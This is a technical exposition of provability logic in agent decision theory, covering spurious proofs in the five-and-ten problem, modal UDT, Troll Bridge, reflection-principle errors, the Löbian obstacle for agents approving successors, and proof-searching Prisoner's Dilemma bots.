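If the agent has a budget k, S can always prove what it does by tracing its whole search, but that proof is far longer than k. The agent still can't prove its own action within its budget, except possibly with a proof whose length is close to k.

The exception comes from the agent's limit on proof length, k. Suppose an agent without an explicit chicken rule looks for every payoff it can prove and takes the action with the highest. Suppose also that S had a proof of "A() = five" with m symbols. Adding r symbols turns it into a proof of "if A() = ten, then U() = M", where M is the highest payoff the agent considers. If m + r is at most k, the agent finds this proof and takes ten, so S has proved a falsehood. Any proof of the agent's own action must therefore be longer than k − r. With k = 10,000 and r = 200, this rules out proofs of up to 9,800 symbols. A proof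 of 9,900 symbols could exist, because adding 200 more would exceed the agent's limit.

An explicit chicken rule has a similar gap. Suppose the agent uses a budget of 10,000 symbols both for the chicken rule and for its proofs about payoffs, and the genuine proof about ten takes 500 symbols. Combining a spurious proof of 9,900 symbols with the genuine one would give a proof of "A() ≠ ten" of about 10,400 symbols. The chicken rule would miss this proof, so the argument against spurious proofs no longer applies. The designer can close the gap by raising the chicken rule's budget to 11,000, as long as combining the two proofs takes fewer than 500 more symbols.

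A budget by itself doesn't prevent the five-and-ten problem. If 0 is the first payoff the agent tries to prove for taking ten, and the agent has no chicken rule, the bounded form of Löb's theorem applies and the agent takes five for all large k. The budget may also be too small for the agent to find the genuine proofs. Slepnev objects that the designer can't determine the right limit from the world's program.

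### Modal UDT

Provability logic is a formal language with the connectives "and", "or" and "not", the box □, and letters for sentences. Its rules are the facts about provability that hold for all sentences, including Löb's theorem. Modal UDT is the version of the agent that can be written in this language. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the algorithm:

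```
def A():
    for u in payoffs, from best to worst:
        for a in actions:
            if provable("if A() = a, then U() = u"):
                return a
    return the first action in the list
```

In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy, the agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions yields a payoff of 3. It finds none, because S can prove that the copies act alike and so neither exploits the other. The agent then tries 2, proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

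The agent has no separate chicken rule because it tries the best payoff first. If S proved A() ≠ a, it would also prove that a yields the best payoff on the list. The agent would then return either a, contradicting S, or another action that S proves to yield that payoff. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent gets the best outcome it can prove attainable.

This protection covers only the agent's own action. Soares and Fallenstein run the same search on a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. S proves that this program doesn't return Med, so S also proves that if it did, the payoff would be 3. If the search tries Med before High, it outputs Med as the best action. A designer therefore can't use this search to get advice about some other program.

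When the agent can't prove a payoff for any action, it defaults to the first action on its list, which may be no better than a random choice. Soares and Fallenstein mention that the agent may lack such proofs in worlds that involve chance or contain other agents that search for proofs about it.

A stronger theory can remove some of these gaps. PA+2 is PA+1 with the added axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and PA+3 and later theories are built the same way. Benja Fallenstein and several colleagues studied problems that can be written in provability logic and are "provably extensional", which means the logic proves that the payoff depends only on the action taken and not on how the agent arrived at it. They proved that for each such problem, modal UDT gets the highest payoff any agent could get if it searches for proofs in PA+n with n large enough.

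The proof has three steps:

1. The true payoff of each action is a fact that can be stated with only the connectives and □. PA+n settles every sentence of this kind once n is large enough, so for some n it proves the whole table of actions and payoffs.
2. PA+n therefore proves that the best action yields the best attainable payoff. The search returns an action when it reaches this pair, if it hasn't done so already.
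3. Suppose it returned an action earlier. The agent takes that action, and since PA+n is sound, it really gets the payoff that the search was trying. No agent can get more than the best attainable payoff, so this payoff equals it.

No single n is enough for all problems. For any agent, there is a problem that rewards doing the opposite of what that agent does, so the agent always fails on it, although a trivial program succeeds. This problem is provably extensional, so if it is built against modal UDT with one n, modal UDT with a larger n solves it.

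### Alternatives in which the theory is inconsistent

Payoffs that depend on whether PA is consistent show why the stronger theory is necessary. In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, Sam Eisenstat changes the five-and-ten problem so that taking ten yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while taking five still yields 5. The agent takes ten if PA proves "if A() = ten, then U() = 10", and otherwise falls back on five.

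PA is consistent, so a program that simply takes ten gets 10. Eisenstat's agent takes five. It can't prove that PA is consistent, which would be reason enough to play safe, but PA also proves that ten would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes ten. By its code, PA proves "if A() = ten, then U() = 10".
2. PA can verify that proof, and so PA also proves that the agent takes ten.
3. PA therefore proves U() = 10, from which it follows that PA is consistent.
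4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA itself can prove, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.
5. PA is therefore inconsistent, and ten pays 0.

The chicken rule doesn't block this proof, because PA doesn't prove that the agent won't take ten. If PA were inconsistent, the agent would find the proof it is looking for and take ten, and PA can't prove its own consistency.

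Eisenstat built the example to refute Scott Garrabrant's conjecture about how to recognise spurious proofs by their length. The conjecture is roughly that if "if p, then q" has a much shorter proof than "if p, then not q", then q is what would really happen if p were true. In the example, the agent searches proofs of up to n symbols. The proof that taking ten wouldn't pay 10 needs only about log n symbols. A proof that taking ten would pay 10 must be longer than n symbols, because otherwise the agent would find it and take ten. The conjecture therefore wrongly implies that taking ten wouldn't pay 10.

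Eisenstat locates the error in step 1, which infers from the action that the search must have succeeded. The search causes the action, so this reasoning runs from effect to cause. Causal models avoid such inferences by cutting the links between an action and its causes before the action's effects are calculated. Nobody has a good way to do the same for logical facts.

Fallenstein found a related oddity in modal UDT. Suppose action 2 always yields 5. Action 1 yields 10, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case it yields 0. Modal UDT takes action 2 and gets 5. A program that always takes action 1 gets 10, because PA is sound and so doesn't prove that the program doesn't take action 1.

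Let X be the sentence "if the agent takes action 1, then PA proves that it doesn't." PA proves X by Löb's theorem. Suppose X is provable and the agent takes action 1. From the proof of X, PA derives that action 1 pays 0. But the agent takes action 1 only if it has proved that action 1 pays 10 or 5, because its search stops at the latest when it proves that action 2 pays 5. The two payoffs conflict, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, as X states. Since X is provable, PA also proves that action 1 pays 0, and the agent takes action 2.

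A provable sentence holds in every situation compatible with PA's axioms. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, these include situations in which "PA is inconsistent" is true, although it is false of the ordinary numbers. When the agent evaluates an action it doesn't in fact take, it can only consider situations in which it takes that action. If its list starts with action 1, the only such situations are those in which PA is inconsistent and the first search succeeds. Action 1 does yield 0 in those situations, but the agent learns nothing useful from them about the world it is in.

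The optimality result covers Eisenstat's problem, because the payoff there depends only on the action and on a fixed fact about PA. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 proves that the action ten yields 10 and takes that action. In Fallenstein's problem the payoff also depends on what PA proves about the agent, so the result doesn't apply. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 and tries action 1 first still gets 10, but if the problem refers to proofs in PA+1 instead, that agent fails too.

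### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* retells Eisenstat's example as a story. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10. If it crosses and PA is consistent, it gets 10. If it doesn't cross, it gets 0.

The agent tries payoffs from best to worst, and at each payoff it tries crossing before staying. Let φ be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The proof takes place inside PA:

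1. Suppose φ has a proof, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or 0, since its search ends at the latest with the proof that staying pays 0.
3. Either payoff conflicts with −10, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", because the "if" part is refutable. This is the first sentence the agent tries, so PA can verify that the agent crosses.
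5. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. It is inconsistent, so the troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10.

Steps 1 to 5 show that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. PA therefore proves φ by Löb's theorem. The agent finds no proof that crossing yields more, so it stays and gets 0, although the bridge would have held.

A commenter on the post, Stuart, objected that this depends on details of the agent's code. One such detail is the order in which the agent considers the actions. Suppose it considers staying before crossing. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would stay. PA can prove this, so PA proves that if the agent crosses, then PA is consistent and the payoff is 10. The agent therefore crosses and gets 10. The same change fixes Eisenstat's example, but not Fallenstein's, where the agent takes action 2 in either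 order.

Demski replies that it would still be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail. In the general version of the problem, he adds, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", and the designer can adjust what counts as dumb to fit each agent's code. The agent then no longer seems to control whether PA is consistent, but it still avoids an action only because taking it would be a sign of its own insanity.

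One commenter on the post thinks the agent's reasoning is sane. As the commenter describes it, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so have proved that it is consistent. That would make it inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. Demski accepts this as a fair summary of the proof. He also accepts the decision to stay, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't show that the bridge is safe. But he objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would blow up, because he thinks it should be unsure.

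Demski's argument applies to evaluating any option. A chess player, for example, has to work out a move's consequences without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise the player might avoid a move because it looks insane, even though it looks that way only because the player avoids it. The commenter replied that Troll Bridge is a rare case, in which an agent can prove that an action would be insane before thinking through its consequences, and asked for an example in chess. Demski didn't give one, but he claims only that a correct theory of what would happen if an agent acted otherwise should get this case right, not that such cases are common.

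The commenter also denied that the agent treats PA's consistency as something it controls, comparing the agent to someone who would jump off a roof only after falsely proving that jumping was wise. That person doesn't choose to be insane by jumping. This describes the proof fairly, since crossing serves there as evidence of an inconsistency that already exists. Demski draws the same comparison with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what the world would look like given the news that the agent had taken it. In the standard objection to that theory, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and the agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of the lesion, even though smoking itself does no harm.

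So the two sides agree that the proof is valid but disagree about whether its conclusion should guide the choice. This makes little difference for the agent that relies only on proofs, because it would have no proof that crossing is safe anyway. It matters more in Demski's version for an agent that weighs probabilities. This agent gives probability 0 to whatever its theory refutes, and its chicken rule is to take any action that has probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if they tie. The troll destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

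Suppose there is a proof that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It expected −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, so only the chicken rule can have made it cross, and the troll destroys the bridge. By Löb's theorem, the agent is therefore certain that crossing yields −10. It would refuse to cross even if a destroyed bridge meant a loss of only 0.000001, however confident it was that its theory is consistent. It gives up a payoff of 10 to avoid a negligible loss that it should consider unlikely, which is hard to defend as correct reasoning.

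Experience doesn't necessarily help. Demski describes a learning agent that sometimes crosses at random, and a troll that also destroys the bridge when the agent does so. A version of this agent that gradually learns which mathematical statements to believe might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop when it finds the proof.

All of these arguments rely on some form of the chicken rule. Without it, an agent is vulnerable to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which Demski considers much more common than trolls. He thinks either someone must find another way to exclude spurious proofs, perhaps through a full theory of what would follow if an algorithm returned something else, or designers must accept that agents of this kind will sometimes refuse to cross a safe bridge.

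## Keeping claims inside the proof system apart from claims about it

Anyone who knows that S is sound can show in a few lines that AntiBot defects. AntiBot's search finds no proof of this within its budget, because proofs in S can't use that knowledge. Four shortcuts that add this knowledge to S, or let an agent treat facts about its search as if S had proved them, lead to false theorems.

### Adding the reflection principle as an axiom

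The reflection principle consists of the implications □φ → φ for every sentence φ. A designer who trusts S accepts all of these implications and might add them to S as axioms. Whether adding them is safe depends on which theory the box refers to.

Suppose T is S plus the axioms □_T φ → φ for every φ, where □_T means "provable in T". One of these axioms is □_T ⊥ → ⊥. Löb's theorem, applied to T, then shows that T proves ⊥, and so T proves every statement. The proof of ⊥ has a fixed length, so an agent that searches T with a large enough budget finds a proof of whatever it looks for. The cart therefore crosses the rotten bridge and gets 0, and DUPOC cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1.

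A single axiom can also make T inconsistent. Let φ be "the bridge holds", and suppose T has □_T φ → φ as an axiom. By Löb's theorem, T proves φ whatever state the bridge is in. If the bridge is rotten, T also proves ¬φ from the load calculation, so T is inconsistent.

If the box refers to the original S instead, every added axiom is true as long as S is sound, so the new theory is sound too. It proves that S is consistent, but it has no axiom about its own soundness.

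### Turning necessitation into an implication

Necessitation lets one infer □A from a proof of A. The implication A → □A instead means that if A is true, then S proves it. People usually confuse the two in the middle of an argument, when they assume A, apply necessitation to get □A, and conclude A → □A. But necessitation applies only to lines that S has proved without assumptions.

FairBot's match with DefectBot shows what goes wrong. Let D be "FairBot defects against DefectBot". PA refutes "DefectBot cooperates", so FairBot's search for a proof of it succeeds only if PA is inconsistent. PA can prove this, so it proves that D is equivalent to ¬□⊥. Now add the implication D → □D:

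1. Suppose D. Then ¬□⊥.
2. By the added implication, □D, and therefore □¬□⊥.
3. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which PA itself can prove, □⊥.
4. Lines 1 and 3 conflict, so D is false and FairBot cooperates with DefectBot.

In fact FairBot defects. Adding A → □A for every sentence A amounts to adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent. The argument above derives □⊥ from the added implications. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, so every implication A → □A holds. The resulting theory is consistent if PA is, but it is unsound, and a designer who tests only for contradictions won't notice the unsoundness.

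The mistake is easy to make because A → □A is a theorem of S for some sentences A. If A is the claim that a search succeeds, as "FairBot cooperates" is, then whenever A is true, S can prove it by tracing the search, and S can also prove that this works in general. Inner necessitation is the case where A has the form □B. The implication can fail when A is the claim that an unlimited search finds nothing. If the search has a budget k, S can always prove what the agent does, but the proof may not fit within k, as happens with AntiBot.

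### Treating a failed search as a refutation

Suppose an agent infers ¬φ whenever it finds no proof of φ in its proof system S. Let G be the Gödel sentence for S. If S is sound, neither G nor ¬G has a proof in S, so the agent infers both ¬G and ¬¬G, which contradict each other.

An agent with a budget makes this error even with ordinary sentences. If the bridge is sturdy but the budget is too small, the agent finds no proof that the bridge holds and no proof that it doesn't, so it infers that both claims are false. Programmers use this rule safely with complete lists. If a timetable lists every train, a train that isn't on it doesn't run. But the proofs an agent can find within its budget don't cover everything that is true.

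The failed search does establish ¬□_k φ. The agent may use this as an extra premise in a later search, because S can already prove it with a long proof. The premise makes some proofs much shorter without adding any theorems. It doesn't help an opponent that searches S alone for a proof about the agent, since that opponent still needs the long proof of the premise.

### Giving the agent its designer's knowledge

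Duclaux and colleagues assume throughout that S is sound, but they use this assumption when reasoning about S from outside. AntiBot shows what happens if the agent's own search may use it too.

Let φ be "AntiBot_k defects". Suppose AntiBot searches a theory T with the axiom □_k φ → φ, where the box refers to proofs in T. Then T has a short proof of φ:

1. Suppose □_k φ. AntiBot finds the proof and cooperates, so φ is false.
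2. By the axiom, φ is true. This is a contradiction, so ¬□_k φ.
3. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which is what φ says.

For large k, this proof fits within the budget. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, so T has proved a false statement. T can also formalize the steps of the search and prove that AntiBot cooperates, which makes T inconsistent.

The same three lines are correct if AntiBot searches S while its designer reasons in S plus the assumption that S is sound. The box then refers to provability in S, a weaker theory than the one the argument uses, so AntiBot never finds the argument.

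The designer can safely put their knowledge into the agent's code. The instruction "If the search finds a proof that the bridge holds, cross" is good because S is sound, and S doesn't have to prove that it's good.

### How much of its own soundness S can prove

For any particular φ and k, S does prove □_k φ → φ. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then S proves φ, and the implication follows. If it has none, S can check every string up to that length and prove ¬□_k φ, and the implication follows because its "if" part is false.

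A proof that checks every string is exponentially long. The truth definitions that give shorter proofs of Con(n) also reduce this proof to a length polynomial in k, because they can be used to show that whatever S proves within k symbols is true. But the proof can't always be short. When φ is ⊥, the implication is Con(k), and Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound applies. When φ is "AntiBot_k defects", the implication needs a proof of nearly k symbols or more, because if a shorter proof existed, AntiBot would find the three-line argument above.

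The claim for all k is ∀k (□_k φ → φ). If φ doesn't mention k, this is equivalent to □φ → φ, which S proves only if it proves φ, by Löb's theorem. So S may prove □_k φ → φ for each particular number k without proving that it holds for all k.

S can even carry out the two-case argument itself, and so prove that every one of these implications is provable:

S ⊢ ∀k □(□_k φ → φ).

To derive ∀k (□_k φ → φ) from this, S would have to infer that the implications are true because they are provable, which again requires the reflection principle.

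S does prove such an implication for all k at once when φ is the cooperation of two DUPOC agents, but the proof relies on the agents' code, not on any assumption about S's soundness.

### The unreliable car

In a parable about an autonomous car, readers disagreed over whether the car's reasoning stays within these limits. The car can take a slow route, which arrives at 2pm, or a fast route, which arrives at 1pm, and it wants to arrive as early as possible. The possible arrival times on its list are 1pm, 2pm and 3pm. Its theory S includes arithmetic, the map and the car's own program:

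```
def choose_route():
    sentences = all sentences of the form
        "if SLOW, arrive at s; and if FAST, arrive at t"
    shuffle(sentences)
    for P in sentences:
        if proof_search(1000000, P):
            return the route with the earlier time in P
```

With three possible times for each route, there are nine sentences. Suppose the shuffle happens to put this one first:

P: "if the car takes SLOW, it arrives at 2pm; and if it takes FAST, it arrives at 3pm."

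P doesn't mention itself or its own proof. But P is about the car's route, and the car's route depends on whether P has a proof. Inside S, the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof of at most a million characters.
2. The car tries P first, so it finds a proof, compares 2pm with 3pm, and takes SLOW.
3. By the map, it arrives at 2pm, so the first half of P is true.
4. The car takes only one route, so it doesn't take FAST. The second half of P is true because its "if" part is false.
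5. So if P has a proof within the limit, P is true.

The parable then applies Löb's theorem and concludes that S proves P. The car takes the slow route and arrives at 2pm, an hour later than it could have. This is the five-and-ten problem with a single sentence covering both actions.

Not every sentence has this effect when it comes first. The table leaves out the three sentences that give both routes the same time, because the program doesn't say how to break a tie.

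| Time for SLOW in the first sentence | Time for FAST | What happens for large budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 2pm | 1pm | The map gives a genuine proof, and the car takes FAST |
| 3pm | 1pm | A self-confirming proof exists, and the car takes FAST |
| 2pm | 3pm | A self-confirming proof exists, and the car takes SLOW |
| 1pm | 2pm or 3pm | No proof exists, and the car tries the next sentence |
| 3pm | 2pm | No proof exists, and the car tries the next sentence |

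In the last two rows, a proof of the sentence would send the car down a route with a different arrival time from the one in the sentence. The system would then have proved a false sentence, which soundness rules out.

If P comes later in the list, the argument may also need a failure certificate. Suppose the car first tries "3pm for SLOW, 2pm for FAST". A proof of that sentence would make the car take FAST, so S needs the certificate to rule out such a proof before it can show that the car acts on P.

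### What the car's critics got right

The first version of the program searched for a proof that P was consistent with the car's model, instead of a proof of P. A reader objected that this amounts to the unsound rule "if P is provably consistent, assume P". A sentence and its negation can both be consistent with the same theory, so the rule can lead to a contradiction. The reader also pointed out that the car's search would always fail, because a consistent theory never proves that any sentence is consistent with it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Both points are correct, and the parable's author changed the program to the version above.

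The same reader worried that the car still used a rule for inferring P from "P is provable", and that it might be confusing "there is a proof of P" with "in some hypothetical situation, I could find a proof of P". The author answered that the car has no such rule. It starts by assuming that a proof exists, works out how its program would respond, and finds that this response makes P true.

Starting from a different sentence shows that this answer is right. Let Q be "if SLOW, arrive at 1pm; and if FAST, arrive at 3pm". If Q has a proof within the limit, the car takes SLOW, just as with P. But according to the map, it then arrives at 2pm, so Q is false. S therefore proves that if Q has a proof within the limit, Q is false. If the car were relying on a hidden reflection rule, it would derive Q as easily as P.

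Another reader said the argument shows only that P is true exactly when the car takes SLOW, without proving either. That equivalence does hold. P implies that the car doesn't take FAST, since the map shows that FAST would get it there at 1pm, not 3pm. But line 5 also connects the truth of P to the existence of a proof, which Löb's theorem requires.

Another complaint was that "if … then" in logic doesn't express what the car's programmers wanted to know, which was what would happen on each route. This is a fair criticism of the design, but it doesn't invalidate any step of the proof. The objection that nothing can contain a perfect model of itself doesn't either, because the proof uses only the car's source code and the map, not the state of every atom in the car.

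The ordinary form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply when the proof search stops at a million characters. With that limit, line 5 is □_k P → P for k = 1,000,000, and S proves an implication of this form for every sentence, including false ones. One reader reached the same conclusion by arguing that the theorem requires a theory closed under deduction, but S is still closed under deduction because the limit applies only to the search.

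The bounded theorem fills the gap, because lines 1 to 5 work the same way for every budget. Let P_k be the sentence P about a car with budget k. S has a single proof of ∀k (□_k P_k → P_k), so for all large k the car finds a proof of P_k and takes SLOW. Nobody has calculated whether a million characters is large enough. If it isn't, the car finds no proof of P, moves on, and may reach the true sentence and take FAST. A car with a smaller budget could then arrive earlier than one with a larger budget.

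Sorting the list would be more reliable than hoping for a suitable budget. It helps to try the best outcome first, as in the five-and-ten problem. If the car starts with the sentences that contain 1pm, it takes FAST.

### An agent that has to approve its successor

The car's argument for P doesn't need S to be sound, but an agent that hands control to another agent seems to. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which can do the same in turn. They call this "tiling" because the pattern repeats.

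Suppose Alice's agent wants to achieve a goal G, and can build a successor. The successor will take an action b only if it finds an S-proof of "if I do b, then G". Alice's agent is equally strict, and builds the successor only if S proves that doing so achieves G. It reasons as follows:

1. The successor will do some action b, but it is impossible to say in advance which one.
2. By the successor's code, S will then have a proof of "if the successor does b, then G".
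3. To conclude that G follows, Alice's agent needs "if this sentence is provable, it is true", for every b the successor might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves this for every b only if it already proves that the successor achieves G, whichever action it takes.

Alice's agent therefore can't use the successor's caution as evidence. Unless there is some other proof that the successor achieves G, the agent takes its fallback instead of building the successor.

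The cart's fallback is to wait and get 3. Suppose it could hand control to a faster copy that will meet bridges whose plans the cart hasn't seen. The copy crosses a bridge only when S proves that the bridge holds. A finite calculation settles whether a bridge holds, so if S is consistent, the copy crosses only bridges that hold. But S doesn't prove its own consistency, so the cart keeps waiting, even if every bridge ahead is sturdy.

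The same difficulty affects an agent's plans for its own future. An agent that keeps its present program also relies on proofs it hasn't found yet. If keeping the program is the fallback, the agent does so without proof, even though it has no better guarantee for its later self than for an identical successor. A Gödel machine at least compares keeping its program with rewriting it. It might be able to prove that a rewrite finds the same proofs sooner, since this doesn't require proving that those proofs are right.

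If the successor sends back a finished proof that a certain bridge holds, Alice's agent can check it and derive the conclusion itself. It can therefore delegate the search for a proof, as long as it keeps the decision to act.

### Stronger theories and smaller budgets

One remedy lets each agent reason in a stronger theory than its successor does. Let S₁ be S plus the reflection principle for S, let S₂ be S₁ plus the reflection principle for S₁, and so on. If S is sound, so are all of these theories. An agent that reasons in S₁ can complete step 3 for a successor that reasons in S, because "if S proves it, it is true" is an axiom of S₁.

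PrudentBot's DefectBot check uses a weaker version of this remedy, in which the stronger theory adds only the assumption that PA is consistent. That assumption is also enough for the cart, but not for every goal. No finite calculation can refute a false claim like "this plan eventually gets the cart home", so if the successor acts on proofs of such claims, the agent needs the reflection principle.

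The hierarchy allows only a finite number of generations, however high the first agent starts. An agent that reasons in S₅ can approve a successor in S₄, which can approve one in S₃, but after five generations the agent reasons in S and can't approve another that reasons in S. Each generation can also prove fewer theorems than the one before.

A similar descent can occur with budgets while the theory stays the same. Since S proves □_k φ → φ for each fixed k, an agent with a large budget can approve a successor with a much smaller one. If that proof takes about k² symbols, for example, an agent with a budget of 10^12 can approve a successor with a budget of 10^6. The budgets of later successors would then fall to 1,000 and about 30, which is too small for almost any proof.

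Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's difficulty arises for the most straightforward design, and they also construct agents that can trust the theory they act on. One later commentator accepts these agents as exceptions but finds something odd about each of them.

### Keeping soundness outside the theory

Another proposal leaves S unchanged and attaches to each claim of soundness an explicit interpretation, which maps the symbols of S to things in the world. A chess program whose rules leave out castling can reason without a logical error and still be wrong about the game. No purely formal proof can show that the symbols fit the world, so the proposal treats soundness as a belief the agent holds about S under a given interpretation. On this view, an agent that already relies on its own S-proofs should also rely on anyone else's, which removes the obstacle to approving a successor.

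A critic asked what the agent does with its belief that S is sound. If the belief plays no part in the agent's decisions, the agent still refuses to build the successor. If the agent uses the belief as an axiom, it now reasons in a stronger theory that proves S is sound but doesn't prove its own soundness, which is the first step of the hierarchy. The proposal's defender replied that both agents may hold such beliefs as long as they accept only proofs in S. The critic answered that an agent limited to S-proofs still has no proof that building the successor is a good idea.

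The defender also argued that the demand for proof is unreasonable, because an agent shouldn't impose on others a demand it can't meet for itself. The critic later conceded that insisting on a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable was a mistake. The objection still holds for any agent that acts only on proofs, because an interpretation gives it no new proofs. The proposal does support accepting finished S-proofs from any source, but Alice's agent could already do that.

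A designer who wants more than this can change the agent's rule for acting. The agent could build a successor whenever S proves that the successor acts only on S-proofs of G. S can prove this from the successor's code, without any claim about its own soundness. The designer, who knows that S is sound, can conclude that the successor's action will achieve G.

Such an agent no longer demands a proof that its successor will succeed, and it can't prove in S that its rule is good. If successors can also use the rule, each generation could build the next one instead of acting, and none would achieve G.

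### Weaker axioms

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) changes the logic instead. He studies formal logics of knowledge and belief, in which Kφ means "the agent knows φ" and Bφ means "the agent believes φ". The standard logics of knowledge include the truth axiom Kφ → φ and also yield Kφ → KKφ, meaning that an agent who knows something knows that it knows it. This second formula is inner necessitation with K in place of the box. An agent that can form self-referential sentences therefore meets all the conditions of Löb's theorem, and with the truth axiom the logic proves that the agent knows everything.

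Ahrenbach keeps the truth axiom and gives up Kφ → KKφ, along with the corresponding principle for belief. Instead, one of his two logics requires that an agent who believes φ doesn't believe that it doesn't know φ. The other requires only that such an agent doesn't know that it doesn't know φ. He shows that neither logic yields Löb's theorem for belief, and calls both safe.

But the truth axiom is still too strong for an agent that can form the sentence κ, "I don't know this sentence":

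1. Suppose Kκ. By the truth axiom, κ is true, so ¬Kκ. This is a contradiction, so ¬Kκ.
2. That is what κ says, so κ.
3. By necessitation, Kκ, which contradicts line 1.

The argument doesn't use Kφ → KKφ. Both of Ahrenbach's logics include the truth axiom and necessitation for knowledge, so they are inconsistent for the self-referential agents he designed them for.

His proof of safety does not account for this because his counterexample to Löb's theorem leaves out self-reference. The counterexample is a model containing a situation in which the agent considers only that situation possible, and so believes exactly what is true there. In that situation, "I don't believe this sentence" would be true if and only if it were false, so the model cannot include such a sentence.

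Using only the axioms for belief avoids this particular contradiction, since beliefs can be false. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents using his logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument that FairBot cooperates needs the principle he removes, but Payor's lemma needs only necessitation and distribution. Agents built on Payor's condition might therefore still cooperate if they reasoned with a shared notion of belief.

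An agent's proof search satisfies inner necessitation, □A → □□A, even if the designer leaves the principle out of a description of the agent. S proves the principle because checking a proof is mechanical.

### Replacing proof with expected payoff

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops the requirement for proof. It defines one agent as trusting another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Its agents compare expected payoffs, and the paper cites Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

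Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches. The simplest concerns a version of updateless decision theory in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with an action for every possible observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in a single calculation, leaving the later agent nothing to decide. They want results that cover step 1 of the successor problem, where the first agent can't predict what the second will do.

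Their next result covers an agent that chooses one action at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a green or red button twice, without remembering the first press, and gets 10 for pressing green both times, 5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other press to be red, it presses red. To exclude such cases, the theorem assumes that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent's trust in itself then comes from the assumption, not from reasoning about how it decides. They then look for more realistic assumptions.

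An agent that reasons with probabilities still needs its language kept separate from its designer's. Demski and colleagues write π* for the agent's policy. After an observation o, the agent evaluates an action a by its expected payoff given that π*(o) = a. Suppose the agent takes five. To someone outside who knows this, "π*(o) = ten" is a contradiction. In the agent's language it means "I take ten", and the agent may not yet know that this is false.

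Demski and colleagues use corner quotes to insert a value from outside into the agent's language, much as a template turns "Hello, {username}" into "Hello, Alice". The condition π* = ⌜π*⌝ specifies exactly which policy the agent follows, while π* = π* gives the agent no information because it is true of any policy.

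## Working out what a given agent will do

To predict an agent's action, start with the sentence φ that it searches for and work out what φ's truth depends on. Suppose the agent has a budget of k and searches a sound theory S. Five questions, taken in order, cover most of the matches described so far:

1. Is φ false? A sound theory proves no falsehoods, so the agent takes its fallback action at every budget.
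2. Is φ true whatever any proof search returns? The agent then usually finds a proof once k is large enough.
3. Would a proof of φ within the budget make φ true? If S proves this for all large k at once, Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that the agent finds a proof for all large k.
4. Are the two programs mirror images, with equal budgets and with cooperation and defection exchanged? They then take opposite actions, as long as S treats the two actions alike. Soundness may show which program does which.
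5. Is φ true only because some other search fails? The agent then needs a failure certificate, and it may be an open question whether one fits within k.

If φ depends on the opponent's search, it helps to predict the opponent first. This settles DUPOC's match with DIMCID, because DIMCID always defects for large k.

DUPOC's action is easiest to work out against the two programs whose own action never changes. Against DefectBot, only the first question is needed. φ is false, so DUPOC defects however many symbols its budget allows.

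Against CooperateBot, φ is true for every k. DUPOC will find a proof of φ for large k if S has a single proof of "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC_k". The truth of φ for every k doesn't guarantee short proofs by itself, because Con(k) is also true for every k and its proofs grow with k.

Duclaux and colleagues show that this single proof exists without writing it out. They use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a theory proves every sentence that holds in all its models. A model is any structure in which the theory's axioms are true. The ordinary numbers are a model of PA, but PA also has models with extra, infinitely large numbers. CooperateBot returns C without reading its input, so it cooperates in every model, whatever k is. But in some models Con(k) fails for an infinitely large k, so PA has no single proof of Con(k) for all k.

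Suppose the general proof takes 5,000 symbols, and substituting a particular k adds 10 log₂ k symbols. With a budget of k = 10,000, DUPOC needs about 5,130 symbols, so it finds the proof and cooperates. The completeness theorem doesn't give the length of the general proof, so the result holds only "for all sufficiently large k".

### Opponents that run DUPOC

Some programs test their opponent by running it. TitForTatBot runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's action. OBot cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. EBot rejects any opponent that fails to defect against DefectBot. It cooperates with the rest, provided that they also cooperate with at least one of two other programs, CooperateBot and a further test program.

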